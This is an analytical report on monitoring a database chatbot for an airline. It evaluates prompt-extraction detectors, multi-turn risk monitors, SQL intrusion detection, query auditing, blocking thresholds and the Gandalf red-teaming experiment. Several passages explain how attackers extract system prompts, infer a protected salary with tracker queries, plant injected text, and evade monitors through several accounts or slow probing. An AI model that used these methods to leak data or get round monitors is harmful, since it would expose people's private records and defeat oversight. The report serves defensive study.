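AdvGuard's false positive rate never exceeded 3.4%, while Prompt Guard 2's reached 12.5% and LLM Guard's reached 7%. AdvGuard has much higher recall only against the last two methods. Against plain rewording, Prompt Guard 2 caught slightly more attacks in two of the five collections, though with many more false alarms.

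With nine harmless queries for every attack, a false positive rate of 3.4% means about 31 false alarms for every 100 attacks caught. Nayan and colleagues report an F1 of 98% for one such case, but that score would require roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless queries. At the stated nine-to-one ratio, F1 would be about 87%, so recall and false positive rates are the safer figures to use.

AdvGuard starts its full analysis only when a component has 30 messages, so a recall near 100% presumably counts earlier messages in the component that AdvGuard flagged only after the chatbot had answered them.

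Another test measured prevention better by running two of the attack methods against a live chatbot, where they could adjust to its answers and refusals. They recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, depending on the method and the chatbot's model, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. PromptKeeper, a defence that checks the chatbot's responses for leaks, did about as well. However, neither attack method was designed to avoid a monitor that looks for similar messages.

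Nayan and colleagues tested how much each step contributes by mixing attacks into three collections of multi-turn conversations and adding the steps one at a time. The prompt score alone caught 69% of the attacks in each collection. Adding the outlier test raised this to 100%, and the graph classifier then mainly reduced false positives. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the false positive rate fell from 18.3% to 6.7% with the outlier test, and then to 3.2% with the classifier.

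The paper calls graph modelling "necessary, not optional", which overstates its results. The outlier test, which uses only the summed similarities, already had an F1 of at least 97% on all three collections. The classifier does help, but less than the paper's wording suggests.

### What AdvGuard would miss

AdvGuard needs a long history. Nayan and colleagues varied the number of related messages required before the full analysis, with these results in one representative case:

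| Related messages required | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 62% | 2.8% |
| 15 | 72% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 98% | 0% |

Conversations in the CoSQL benchmark average about ten turns, so the full analysis would never begin in most sessions like those. The airline would then depend on the prompt score, which caught 69% of the attacks in the step-by-step test but at least 95% in a separate test with other attack collections. Its value therefore depends heavily on the kind of attack.

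The test streams were also unlike ordinary sessions. They contained thousands of queries, and the harmless ones in the main test came from collections such as school mathematics problems and film reviews. A gate agent who looks up 40 passengers in one shift sends 40 messages that differ little except in the name. AdvGuard would probably put them in one large component, and the classifier would have to recognise that component as harmless even though its training data may not have included such a pattern.

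AdvGuard also showed no advantage against prompt injection in general. On 1,094 queries from a public collection, it caught 94.31% of attacks, the same as LLM Guard, with almost the same false positive rate. This is plausible if the collection contains separate attacks rather than long attempts by one person. In the same test, Prompt Guard 2 had a recall of 9% and a false positive rate of 94%, which looks as if its labels were swapped.

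### Conversations that move towards harm

A patient attacker may avoid repetition and approach the goal through a series of different questions. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call the result Conversational Risk Accumulation. They define it as a session that breaks a policy even though no single turn scores high enough to raise an alarm. Their framework, published in July, calculates three signals after every turn:

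- **Drift** is one minus the cosine similarity between the user's original purpose and a summary of the current conversation.
- **Accumulated disclosure** measures how much sensitive information the chatbot has revealed about each person, organisation or place.
- **Falling resistance** is the rate at which the chatbot's refusals decline over the last few turns, which may mean that the user is wearing it down.

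Accumulated disclosure is the most relevant to a database. Each kind of fact has a weight: 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. For one person, let *a* be the share of the listed facts that the chatbot has revealed, *w* the sum of their weights, and $w_{\max}$ the sum for all listed facts. The score is

$$S_2 = \frac{w}{w_{\max}} \, a^2$$

The square makes the score rise faster as the profile nears completion. Suppose the airline lists four facts about a passenger: name (public), seat (internal), destination (confidential) and passport number (restricted). After the chatbot reveals the name and seat, the score is (0.15/0.70) × 0.5² = 0.05. The destination raises it to 0.28, above the suggested warning level of 0.20, and the passport number raises it to 1.

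To test the framework, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 sessions of eight user messages each. Half were attacks, and half were harmless sessions on matching topics. The attacks split a forbidden request into fragments, wore down the chatbot's refusals, or collected facts about a person. In a second version of the dataset, a language model reworded the templates. In the table, AUC again measures how well the scores rank attacks above harmless sessions. Each false positive rate uses a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks in a separate set of sessions.

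| Method | Original: AUC | Original: false positive rate | Reworded: AUC | Reworded: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the three signals | 0.60 | 66.7% | 0.57 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.99 | 0.8% | 0.83 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.92 | 29.2% | 0.92 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the full conversation | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

The weighted sum was barely better than chance. It did worst on attacks that collect facts about a person, with an AUC of 0.16 on the original set. The harmless sessions on this theme were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained more names and places than the attacks, so they scored as more sensitive. An airline could avoid this error by taking its weights from its own database columns.

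CRA-Net is a small neural network that learns how the signals develop from turn to turn. It detected attacks almost perfectly until the researchers reworded the templates, so it had partly memorised them. CRA-Net DA has extra training to stop it from relying on features of one kind of attack, and its AUC stayed high after the rewording. Neither version reliably detected unfamiliar kinds of attack. When the original training data contained no attacks that collect facts, both rated every such attack less suspicious than every harmless session. With four other kinds of attack in training, their AUC on fact-collecting attacks was only 0.42 and 0.51. Mishra and colleagues therefore don't recommend CRA-Net for kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

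On 750 human-written attack conversations and 222 ordinary chats of the same length, CRA-Net had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold set on the artificial sessions it caught only 21% of the attacks. The AUC may overstate its performance, because the attacks and the ordinary chats came from different collections. Qwen3Guard, a safety model that reads the full conversation, had an AUC of 0.997. CRA-Net is much faster and gives a score after each turn, but it isn't more accurate.

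Session detectors can also get misleading scores when attacks and comparison sessions differ in length. In CoSafe, a public collection that Mishra and colleagues also used, every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison session has one. Counting messages separates them perfectly, and the weighted sum did nearly as well. When the researchers used ordinary three-message chats for comparison instead, the weighted sum's AUC fell to 0.08, because harmless chats change topic more than these attacks do and the drift signal counted topic changes as a sign of attack.

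False alarms depend strongly on the threshold. When trained on five kinds of attack, CRA-Net DA flagged every ordinary chat in a public collection at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. A detector this sensitive to small changes in the threshold would be hard to rely on. Mishra and colleagues recommend the higher threshold and report 100% recall there, compared with 90% at the lower one. Raising a threshold can't catch more attacks in the same sessions, so the two recall figures cannot both be right for the same test set.

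The experiments tested for false alarms only on public chats, not on business conversations. A version of the monitoring for agents that query databases would track which tables and fields each query reads and whether access is widening, but it is proposed only as a hypothesis to test.

### Learning each user's normal SQL

Database security specialists were building monitors of this kind long before chatbots. *Leveraging Large Language Models for SQL Behavior-Based Database Intrusion Detection* (Shlezinger, Akirav et al., 2025) gives an overview of that work, distinguishing methods that compare the syntax of queries, methods that also use their context, and methods that look for unusual changes in the data. These methods are often meant to detect masqueraders, who log in with somebody else's password.

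Shlezinger and colleagues use small language models to learn normal behaviour during a period in which they assume all queries are legitimate. One part of their system looks for queries unlike those the organisation usually runs, such as a command to delete a table. DistilBERT, a compact language model, turns each query into a vector, and three standard outlier detectors measure how far that vector is from those of normal queries. Attacks tend to score higher in the researchers' plots, but the paper gives no recall or false positive rate for this part.

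The other part looks for queries that are normal for the organisation but not for the user. A classifier estimates the probability that each user wrote a given query. It raises an alarm if another user is more likely to have written the query than the account's user, or if the probability for the account's user is below that user's threshold. In the paper's example, one user's least typical query had a probability of 0.868, which became that user's threshold. A later query from the same account with a probability of 0.80 would raise an alarm.

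The best model had an F1 of 0.98 on a simulated database with three groups of users (human resources, finance and database administrators) and 0.97 on a customer-management system that the researchers installed themselves. With the smallest training sets, its scores were only 0.66 and 0.61. The simulated database had only about 100 distinct queries per group, so the test queries were probably very similar to those in training. The scores also seem to measure mainly how well the models assign queries to the right user, which is easier than detecting an attacker who imitates that user.

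A chatbot makes this kind of profiling harder because the same language model writes the SQL for everyone. When people write their own SQL, their habits can identify them. With a chatbot, the monitor would have to rely on the tables, columns and rows that a user asks for. Like a row-level rule, it also needs the identity of the user who made the request.

Some of the data cleaning would remove the evidence that the airline needs. Shlezinger and colleagues replace every value in a query with a question mark, which hides whose booking the user requested. They also delete each user's duplicate queries, which hides how often the user asked. The cleaned data might still reveal a gate agent who suddenly reads the payroll table, but not one who keeps looking up the same passenger for two weeks. To detect the repeated lookups, the airline would need to count how often each employee opens each passenger's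 record.

### How two permitted totals reveal one salary

Some series of queries are certain to leak data, and detecting them doesn't require judging the user's intent. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish access controls, which determine who may read which data, from inference controls, which prevent people from working out confidential facts by combining answers. The row-level rules and column permissions discussed earlier are access controls. *Secure Databases* (1979) points out that such controls keep no record of the information already given out.

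The classic example comes from Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, also published in 1979. They invented a university department with 12 employees, whose salaries are confidential. Users may see totals but not individual records. These are the five women:

| Name | Field | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
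| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

An obvious safeguard is to refuse totals for a single person. The database also has to refuse a total for 11 of the 12 employees, because subtracting it from the total for all 12 reveals the remaining employee's figure. Suppose it answers only for groups of two to ten people.

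A user who knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science asks for the total salary of all women, which is $90,000. The user then asks for the total for all women except professors of computer science, which is $75,000. Both groups are large enough for the database to answer the queries, but the difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

Raising the minimum group size doesn't help much. Denning and colleagues show that a user can work out the total for every small group in the database with a single suitable group, which they call a general tracker. Here the seven men are such a group. The total for the men plus Dodd is $119,000, and the total for the women, who already include Dodd, is $90,000. Together these count Dodd twice and everybody else once. Subtracting the total for all employees, $194,000, again leaves Dodd's $15,000.

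If *k* is the smallest group the database will answer for and *n* is the number of records, any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members works as a general tracker. To rule out such groups by size alone, the database would have to refuse totals for any group smaller than about a quarter of its records, which would make it nearly useless for statistics.

A text-to-SQL chatbot makes it easy to ask for such totals, but known relationships between columns are also a risk, as in Fei and Yang's example of hourly wages and hours worked. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* proposes a way to answer queries so that such relationships reveal nothing about the protected values.

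### Auditing what a user could already work out

Similar wording is a poor guide to this kind of leak. The two questions about women's salaries resemble each other, but so do many harmless pairs. The leak depends on which people each total includes, and a monitor can check this exactly by keeping a record of past answers, a method known as query auditing.

Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* describes an early version, the audit expert by Chin and Ozsoyoglu. It stores each answered total as a row with a 1 for each person included and a 0 for everyone else. With the five women in alphabetical order, the row for the first total is 1 1 1 1 1 and the row for the second would be 1 0 1 1 1. Subtracting the second row from the first gives 0 1 0 0 0. A row with a single 1 means the user could calculate one person's salary, so the database refuses the second query.

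The method is exact for totals, but the work for each new query grows with the square of the number of records, so a million passengers would require a million times as much work as a thousand. It also doesn't prevent approximate disclosure, such as learning that a salary lies within a narrow range. A simpler rule would refuse any query about a group that shares more than a few people with an earlier group. Denning and Schlorer reject this rule because ordinary statistics often overlap. After publishing the total for all employees, for example, the database could hardly publish anything else.

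Refusals can leak information too. Suppose a user knows that three colleagues earn $60,000 in total and asks for the highest of the three salaries. If the answer is more than $20,000, the user can't tell who earns what. If it is exactly $20,000, all three must earn the same, so an auditor that checks the true answer before responding refuses. The user can work out why it refused and learns all three salaries anyway.

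Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, solve this by requiring the auditor to decide without using the true answer to the new question. It may use only the questions and its earlier answers, which the user also knows. The user could therefore predict every refusal and learns nothing from it. The lecture notes *Query Auditing* emphasise that this protection is provable. However, the auditor must always refuse the question about the highest salary, even when the answer would have been harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* extends safe refusals to mixtures of totals, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

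A chatbot that explains its refusals may leak the data it is protecting. For example, telling a user that an answer would reveal somebody's salary may help the user work out that salary.

Adding random noise to the totals is an alternative that requires less query history. But if the noise is different each time, a user can repeat the question and average out the noise. Denning and Schlorer therefore want equivalent questions to receive the same noisy answer, which is difficult when users can phrase a condition in many ways. For most purposes they favour combining simple restrictions with noise, and using audit trails to show whether a user has been trying to obtain restricted data. An airline could likewise use a chatbot monitor to supplement restrictions and noise.

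### Several accounts, slow probing and stored histories

Every monitor described here depends on correctly grouping related queries. Two employees can learn Dodd's salary by each asking for one of the salary totals and comparing the answers, and each employee's query history will look harmless. Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers with several accounts from the attacks that AdvGuard is meant to stop. They argue that spreading queries over accounts takes more resources and makes an attack less efficient, but they did not measure by how much. An attacker probably needs few extra resources if anyone can open an account with an email address, and more if each account belongs to an employee.

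Grouping queries by the records they access would help in some cases. If the airline counts how often anyone looks up a given passenger, it can notice unusual interest in that person even when the requests come from several accounts. This wouldn't help detect attempts to extract the system prompt, because the prompt is the same for everyone and a user can ask for it without naming any record.

An attacker who probes slowly can exploit a monitor's limited memory. AdvGuard resets its graph at fixed intervals, such as every 24 hours, and keeps only the 20 highest-scoring components. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that resets allow slow attacks, although each reset makes both the attacker and the monitor start over. Mishra and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their disclosure score. If it covers only recent turns, it can miss a person whom the user mentions early and returns to much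 later. No time limit on memory is safe for salary totals, because an attacker can still subtract a January total from a June total if the salaries have not changed.

A longer memory means storing more about users and the people they ask about. None of these studies measures this privacy risk, and they mention it mainly when comparing designs. Mishra and colleagues see a drawback in using a commercial language model as the judge, because the operator would have to send it full conversations. Their own disclosure score avoids this, but it works by building a list of sensitive facts about each person. Shlezinger and colleagues replace values with question marks, which makes a log less revealing but also less useful.

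To expose the gate agent, the airline's log would have to record which employee looked up which passenger, and when. The log would then contain much of the travel information the agent was after, so the airline would need to restrict access to it and block the chatbot's own database account from reading it.

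## Risk scores and blocking thresholds

A gate agent who looks up the same passenger every day for two weeks may be stalking that passenger or dealing with a long-running complaint. A monitor can give the agent's session a high risk score, but the airline still has to decide how the chatbot should respond. Refusing the next question is one option, but it does some harm whenever the suspicion is wrong.

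### From a score to an action

The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What happens | Whom it can stop | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The chatbot answers and the software logs the request | Nobody, though the log may help later | None |
| Ask for confirmation | The user approves a description of the action before it runs | People making mistakes | A few seconds |
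| Require a stronger login | The user enters a code from a phone, for example | Someone with a stolen password | Perhaps half a minute |
| Restrict the query | The software removes sensitive columns or limits the number of rows | Anyone who wants the data it removes | An incomplete answer |
| Send to a person | An employee reviews the request before it runs | Attackers whom the reviewer recognises | A wait of minutes or hours |
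| Block | The chatbot refuses this message | The current attempt | No answer, and the work of rewording |
| End the session | The chatbot refuses all further messages | An attacker who needs more tries | Loss of the service |

Database researchers designed graded responses long before chatbots. For a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *Mechanisms for Database Intrusion Detection and Response*, Kamra (2010) built them into PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. Like the monitor by Shlezinger and colleagues, the system looks for queries that don't fit a user's or role's usual SQL. The mildest responses let an unusual query run and at most log it or alert an administrator. Intermediate responses "taint" the query, letting it run but watching the user more closely, or suspend it until the user takes a further step, such as logging in again. The most severe abort the query, disconnect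 the user or take away privileges.

Kamra wanted these middle options because unusual queries often have innocent explanations. If a user who has rarely opened a table suddenly reads every column of it, the cause may be theft or a one-off bulk transfer. The administrator therefore writes rules based on circumstances such as the user's role, the time of day, the network address and the tables involved. Under one example rule, if a user without administrator rights tries to change system tables from the office network, the database suspends the query and asks the user to log in again. The query runs if the login succeeds; otherwise, the database aborts it and disconnects the user.

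Another of the example rules ignores all unusual queries from administrators on the office network during working hours. This prevents many false alarms, but a dishonest administrator who works only in the office during those hours will never set off an alarm. Kamra's system does stop a single dishonest administrator from rewriting the rules, because it accepts a change only if several administrators have signed it.

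Kamra's experiments measured how much the response rules slow the database down, so they give no evidence about which rules best separate attackers from honest users.

### Confirmation in AskDB

A more recent example is *AskDB* (Phan, Mai and colleagues, November 2025), a chatbot that answers questions about a database and does administrative work on it. Its language model classifies each request as low or high risk. A request is high-risk if it would change anything in the database, concerns a table that is large or contains sensitive information, or is a vague administrative order, such as to clean up old logs.

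AskDB runs low-risk requests directly. For a high-risk request, it shows the user a step-by-step plan with warnings and waits for an answer such as "yes". It requires two confirmations before it deletes or empties a table.

If an airline employee asks the chatbot to remove old cancelled bookings, the model might plan to delete every cancelled booking, including those of passengers still waiting for a refund. The employee can spot the mistake and reject the plan. An attacker who wanted to destroy the bookings would approve it, even if asked to confirm twice. AskDB's protection of personal data has the same weakness, because the person who asks for the data also approves the request.

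Confirmation should be more useful against indirect injection, where the person who confirms is the victim. In experiments by Pedro and colleagues, planted text made a chatbot change a user's email address without telling the user. Someone who had only asked about jobs would probably reject a plan to change it. But AskDB's model both rates the risk and writes the plan, so planted text might make it rate the change as low-risk or describe it misleadingly. It would be safer to have ordinary software check the generated SQL and ask for confirmation. AskDB already has separate functions for reading and changing data, so a developer could add a fixed check to the one that changes data.

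Phan and colleagues tested how well AskDB answers questions, using a simulated user who approved every request for confirmation. They did not test whether the model recognises high-risk requests or whether real users read the plans before typing "yes".

### Why most alarms are false

The right response to a flagged message depends on how likely the message is to be an attack. This probability is the detector's precision, and it can be very low even for a detector with good test results, because attacks are rare.

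Suppose the airline's chatbot receives 100,000 messages, 100 of which are attacks. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2.7%, the rate of the classifier and SQL filter in the flight-database test. It flags 95 attacks and 2.7% of the 99,900 harmless messages, or about 2,700. With *b* as the share of messages that are attacks, *R* as recall and *F* as the false positive rate, precision is

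$$\frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.027} \approx 3.4\%$$

About 29 out of 30 alarms are false. People tend to overlook this because they think about how accurate the detector is and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to systems that look for break-ins in computer logs. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector flags all 20, its false positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

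Better recall would hardly help the airline either. If the detector caught all 100 attacks, precision would rise only from 3.4% to 3.6%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection detectors at that rate. Their detector caught 65.3% of the attacks in their benchmark, while the best earlier one, Meta's PromptGuard, caught 9.4%. If the PromptShield detector performed as well for the airline, it would raise about 65 real alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of roughly 40%, but it would miss 35 attacks instead of five.

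Those results may not apply to the airline, however, because Jacob and colleagues' benchmark is about injections in the data that an application passes to its model. They count everything that people type directly into an ordinary chatbot as harmless, on the grounds that users are unlikely to attack themselves. A database chatbot must also handle users who attack other people's data.

False alarms also affect how staff treat the real ones. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations and paper mills and on large ships, which suggest that most would lose faith in an alarm system long before half of its alarms were false. At the time, nobody had run such experiments on computer security staff. The workload is also a problem. At five minutes each, the airline's 2,792 alarms would take about 233 hours to review.

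### Setting a threshold from costs

Blocking flagged messages can be right even when precision is low, because a missed attack may do so much more harm than a wrongly blocked question that the airline should accept many false alarms. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule for this trade-off.

Let *p* be the probability that a message is an attack, $C_F$ the cost of a false block and $C_M$ the cost of a missed attack. Blocking the message costs $(1-p)\,C_F$ on average, and allowing it costs $p\,C_M$. If correct decisions cost nothing, the airline should block when

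$$p \ge \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a missed attack does 500 times as much harm as a false block, the chatbot should block any message with more than a 1/501 chance, or about 0.2%, of being an attack. The airline's flagged messages have a 3.4% chance of being attacks, so the airline should block them. Without the detector, the 100 attacks would do as much harm as 50,000 false blocks. With it, the five missed attacks do as much harm as 2,500 false blocks, and the false alarms add about 2,700 more, for a total of 5,200.

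If a miss costs only ten times as much as a false block, the airline would be better off without blocking. The attacks would cost 1,000 without the detector, while misses and false blocks together would cost about 2,750 with it. Using this detector to block messages is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least 28 times as much as a false block.

The rule needs a true probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. Developers often train detectors on collections in which attacks are far more common than in real traffic. Elkan shows how to correct for this. If attacks make up a share *b* of the training data and *b*′ of the real traffic, the corrected probability *p*′ follows from

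$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose half of the training messages were attacks, compared with one in 1,000 of the airline's messages. A score of 0.95 then corresponds to a 1.9% probability that the message is an attack, and the 0.2% threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.67. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false block, the score has to reach 0.99 to justify blocking.

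The correction assumes that the proportion of attacks has changed since training, but that attacks and harmless messages otherwise look the same. Tests on unfamiliar data, such as Shire and Kim's, show that this assumption can fail badly. Elkan also notes that some classifiers rank examples well but give probabilities that are far too extreme. For those classifiers, it is better to choose the threshold by testing on realistic data.

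Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculate the average cost of each available setting from its measured error rates, which avoids the need for probabilities. They use data from a 1998 test that simulated the network traffic of a US Air Force base, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions. When a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the setting with the lowest average cost for one detector detected 72% of the intrusions and had a false positive rate of 0.015%. At that setting, only about a quarter of the alarms would be real.

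With the same costs, treating every session as an intrusion would be cheapest if more than 0.71% of sessions were intrusions. For the airline, that would mean switching off the chatbot. Ulvila and Gaffney also argue against choosing a detector by AUC, the measure that Mishra and colleagues use for several of their session monitors. AUC covers all thresholds, but the airline will use only one, and the best one depends on the airline's costs and how common attacks are.

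The harm from false alarms and missed attacks is hard to estimate. It includes the time spent investigating false alarms, the disruption they cause users, and the work of repairing damage after a missed attack. Companies rarely share figures on these.

### More than two responses

Some missed attacks do more harm than others. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. If it approves a fraudulent payment, it loses the amount of the payment, so it should be more suspicious of large ones. Similarly, a query that returns one booking can do less harm than one that returns the whole table. A useful risk score therefore combines the probability of an attack with the harm the query could do. The airline can estimate that harm from the generated SQL, which shows the tables and columns the query would read.

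The same reasoning works for any number of responses. The airline calculates the average cost of each one and chooses the cheapest. The table shows this comparison for three responses to a message with a 3.4% chance of being an attack. The costs are invented, and the $200 is based on the assumption that a stronger login stops four out of five attackers.

| Response | Cost if harmless | Cost if an attack | Average cost |
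|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $0 | $1,000 | $34.00 |
| Require a stronger login | $1 | $200 | $7.77 |
| Block | $10 | $0 | $9.66 |

If the airline could only allow or block, it would block this message. If it can also ask for a stronger login, blocking is cheapest only when the probability of an attack is above 4.3%. The airline should ask for the login when the probability is between 0.12% and 4.3%, and answer when it is lower than 0.12%.

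A stronger login may well stop a thief who has an employee's password, but it does nothing against customers who attack from their own accounts, because they can complete it. If the attackers are customers, the login option would cost about $35 on average, which is more than allowing the message would cost, and the airline should block the message.

### The Gandalf experiment

The calculations above treat each message separately, but an attacker can try again after a refusal. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) therefore measure both security and the burden on users over whole sessions. They work at Lakera, the security company that makes the Lakera Guard detector.

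Their threat model has three parties: a developer, attackers and honest users. Attackers and users both send a series of messages, and attackers can learn from each answer or refusal. The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attackers who never succeed. The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of honest sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. For a defence *D*, the two combine into a single score called developer utility:

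$$V^{\lambda}(D) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AFR}(D) + \lambda\,\mathrm{SCR}(D)$$

The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, according to how much honest users' convenience matters relative to security. If 80% of attackers fail and 60% of honest sessions finish without a block, the score at λ = 0.4 is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.72.

The formula has no separate term for how rare attackers are, so λ has to include that as well. If a share π of sessions are attacks, and a successful attack costs *C* times as much as an interrupted honest session, the value of λ that minimises the total cost is

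$$\lambda = \frac{1-\pi}{(1-\pi) + \pi C}$$

With one attack in 1,000 sessions and *C* = 500, λ is 0.67. A developer who set λ to 0.1 because security seemed much more important would block far too much.

To measure how often attackers fail, the researchers used Gandalf, a public online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a secret password. Players prove success by entering the password, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked. In a trial in October and November 2024, they randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of chatbot: a general assistant, a text summariser or a chatbot restricted to one topic. They collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions. A session is one player's attempt at one level.

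Players started with an undefended chatbot, then faced one with a short instruction to protect the password. Those who succeeded met three stronger defences in random order: a check for particular words, a second model call that checked the exchange, and a long defensive prompt. The last level combined all three. Without random assignment, a defence might look strong only because weaker players had faced it.

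The table gives the results for GPT-4 as a general assistant. The researchers measured false positives separately, on 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public collection and 60 harmless prompts, such as questions about ciphers or password safety, that they wrote to resemble attacks.

| Defence | Attackers who failed | Average tries by those who succeeded | False positives, ordinary prompts | False positives, borderline prompts |
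|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Word check | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Model check | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long prompt | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All combined | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The combined defence includes the long prompt but looks weaker than the long prompt alone, because the only players who reached it were unusually skilled ones who had already beaten all three of the stronger defences. Even those who beat it needed 87 tries on average.

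The three stronger defences are easier to compare with each other, but the researchers put more work into the long prompt than into the model check. The long prompt also mistakenly contained a second, wrong password for the first three weeks, though the researchers believe this made little difference. The table therefore doesn't show that prompts are generally better than detectors.

A defensive prompt can also make answers worse without blocking anything, and the session completion rate does not measure this. With the long prompt, GPT-4's typical answer was about 15% shorter than without any defence. Length is a crude measure of quality, but the drop suggests that honest users get worse answers.

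### When several defences disagree

Pfister and colleagues next tested whether the three stronger defences stop the same attacks. They took the last prompt from each session at those levels, left out any that the short prompt already blocked, and ran the rest against all three. Only 14.5% of these attacks were blocked by every defence, but 87% were blocked by at least one.

They rightly take this as evidence that the defences catch different attacks, but the overlap is about what chance would produce. If three independent defences each blocked half of the attacks, 12.5% of the attacks would be blocked by all three and 87.5% by at least one.

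The developer has to decide how many defences must flag a prompt before the chatbot refuses it. If one is enough, the chatbot stops 87% of the attacks but also refuses 38% of the borderline prompts. Requiring all three reduces refusals of borderline prompts to 1%, but the chatbot then stops only 15% of the attacks.

At λ = 0.75, refusing a message when any of the three defences flags it gives a developer utility of 0.68. That is worse than using none of them, which scores 0.75 because it blocks no honest users. Refusing only when all three flag the message scores 0.78. The best rule the researchers found, which depends on which defences flag the message, scores 0.85. They chose that rule using the same data they used to score it, so its advantage may be smaller on new messages.

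### Ending a session after repeated flags

Since most single alarms are false, the airline could wait for more evidence before it responds, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes.

Pfister and colleagues tested a rule that ends a session once the defence has flagged a set number of messages. They selected successful attacks whose final prompt had escaped all three defences, then ran every prompt from those sessions through the defences again. With the combined defence and a limit of three flags, the rule would have ended 75% of these sessions because the defence flagged earlier, failed attempts.

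The 75% comes from the recorded prompts of players who faced no lockout. In the game, a flagged message led only to a refusal, so players had little reason to avoid flags. With a lockout, they might have tried fewer obvious attacks or started again in a new session. The rule also can't stop anyone who succeeds within the first three messages. At λ = 0.4, the best limit was two flags, but this was for honest users who send only borderline prompts.

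The experiment also differs from the airline's situation because the password had to be kept from every player, whereas a booking is secret only from some users. The models are old, and none of the players were honest users. The false positive rates on borderline prompts are also imprecise because there were only 60 such prompts. For GPT-4 with the combined defence, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 40%.

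### What a lockout costs honest users

Because the game had no honest users, Pfister and colleagues had to construct their sessions artificially. They assumed that each message has the same chance *f* of a false flag, whatever happened earlier in the session. For a session of *L* messages and a limit of *T* flags, the probability that an honest user avoids the lockout is then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \binom{L}{k} f^k (1-f)^{L-k}$$

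They averaged this over the session lengths of attackers, who may send more messages than ordinary users. The next table applies the formula to sessions of 20 messages. The four rates are the target from the discussion of base rates, GPT-4's rate on ordinary prompts with the combined defence, the rate from the flight-database test, and GPT-4's rate on borderline prompts.

| False positive rate per message | At least one flag | At least two flags | At least three flags |
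|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 1.9% | 32% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2.7% | 42% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 26.3% | 99.8% | 98% | 93% |

At a false positive rate of 2.7% per message, a detector that blocks every flagged message would interrupt 42% of honest sessions at least once. Ending sessions at the third flag would cut off only 1.6% of honest sessions. A small false positive rate per message can therefore be a serious nuisance over a whole conversation, even if few users are locked out.

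The 1.6% is probably too low, because false flags are unlikely to be independent. A gate agent who has to "override" seat assignments will use that word all day. A customer whose harmless question gets blocked may reword it and set off the detector again. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, a user whose normal work consists of messages that look like attacks. An airline employee who handles account security might come close.

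Suppose 5% of users have a false positive rate of 30%, because of their job or the way they write, and the other 95% have a rate of about 1.3%. The average is still 2.7%. The share of 20-message sessions with at least one flag falls from 42% to 26%, because the flags are concentrated on fewer people. But the share with three or more rises from 1.6% to 5%, and nearly all of those sessions come from the 5% of users with the high rate. These users would be locked out of almost every long conversation, and the average false positive rate would not show this.

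The airline could find such a group by counting flags per user in its own logs. It could also respond to the third flag with a human review instead of a lockout. If its 100,000 messages came in 5,000 sessions of 20, between 80 and 250 sessions by honest users would need a review. At five minutes each, these reviews would take 7 to 21 hours, compared with about 225 hours to check every false alarm separately.

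## Tests against attackers who adapt, and the theoretical limits

Players in the Gandalf game could read each refusal and change their next message. Most tests of detectors instead run a fixed list of attacks once and report the share caught. That share is a poor predictor of how well a detector works against attackers who can try again.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a detector misses a share *m* of attacks and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries gets through is

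$$1 - (1-m)^k$$

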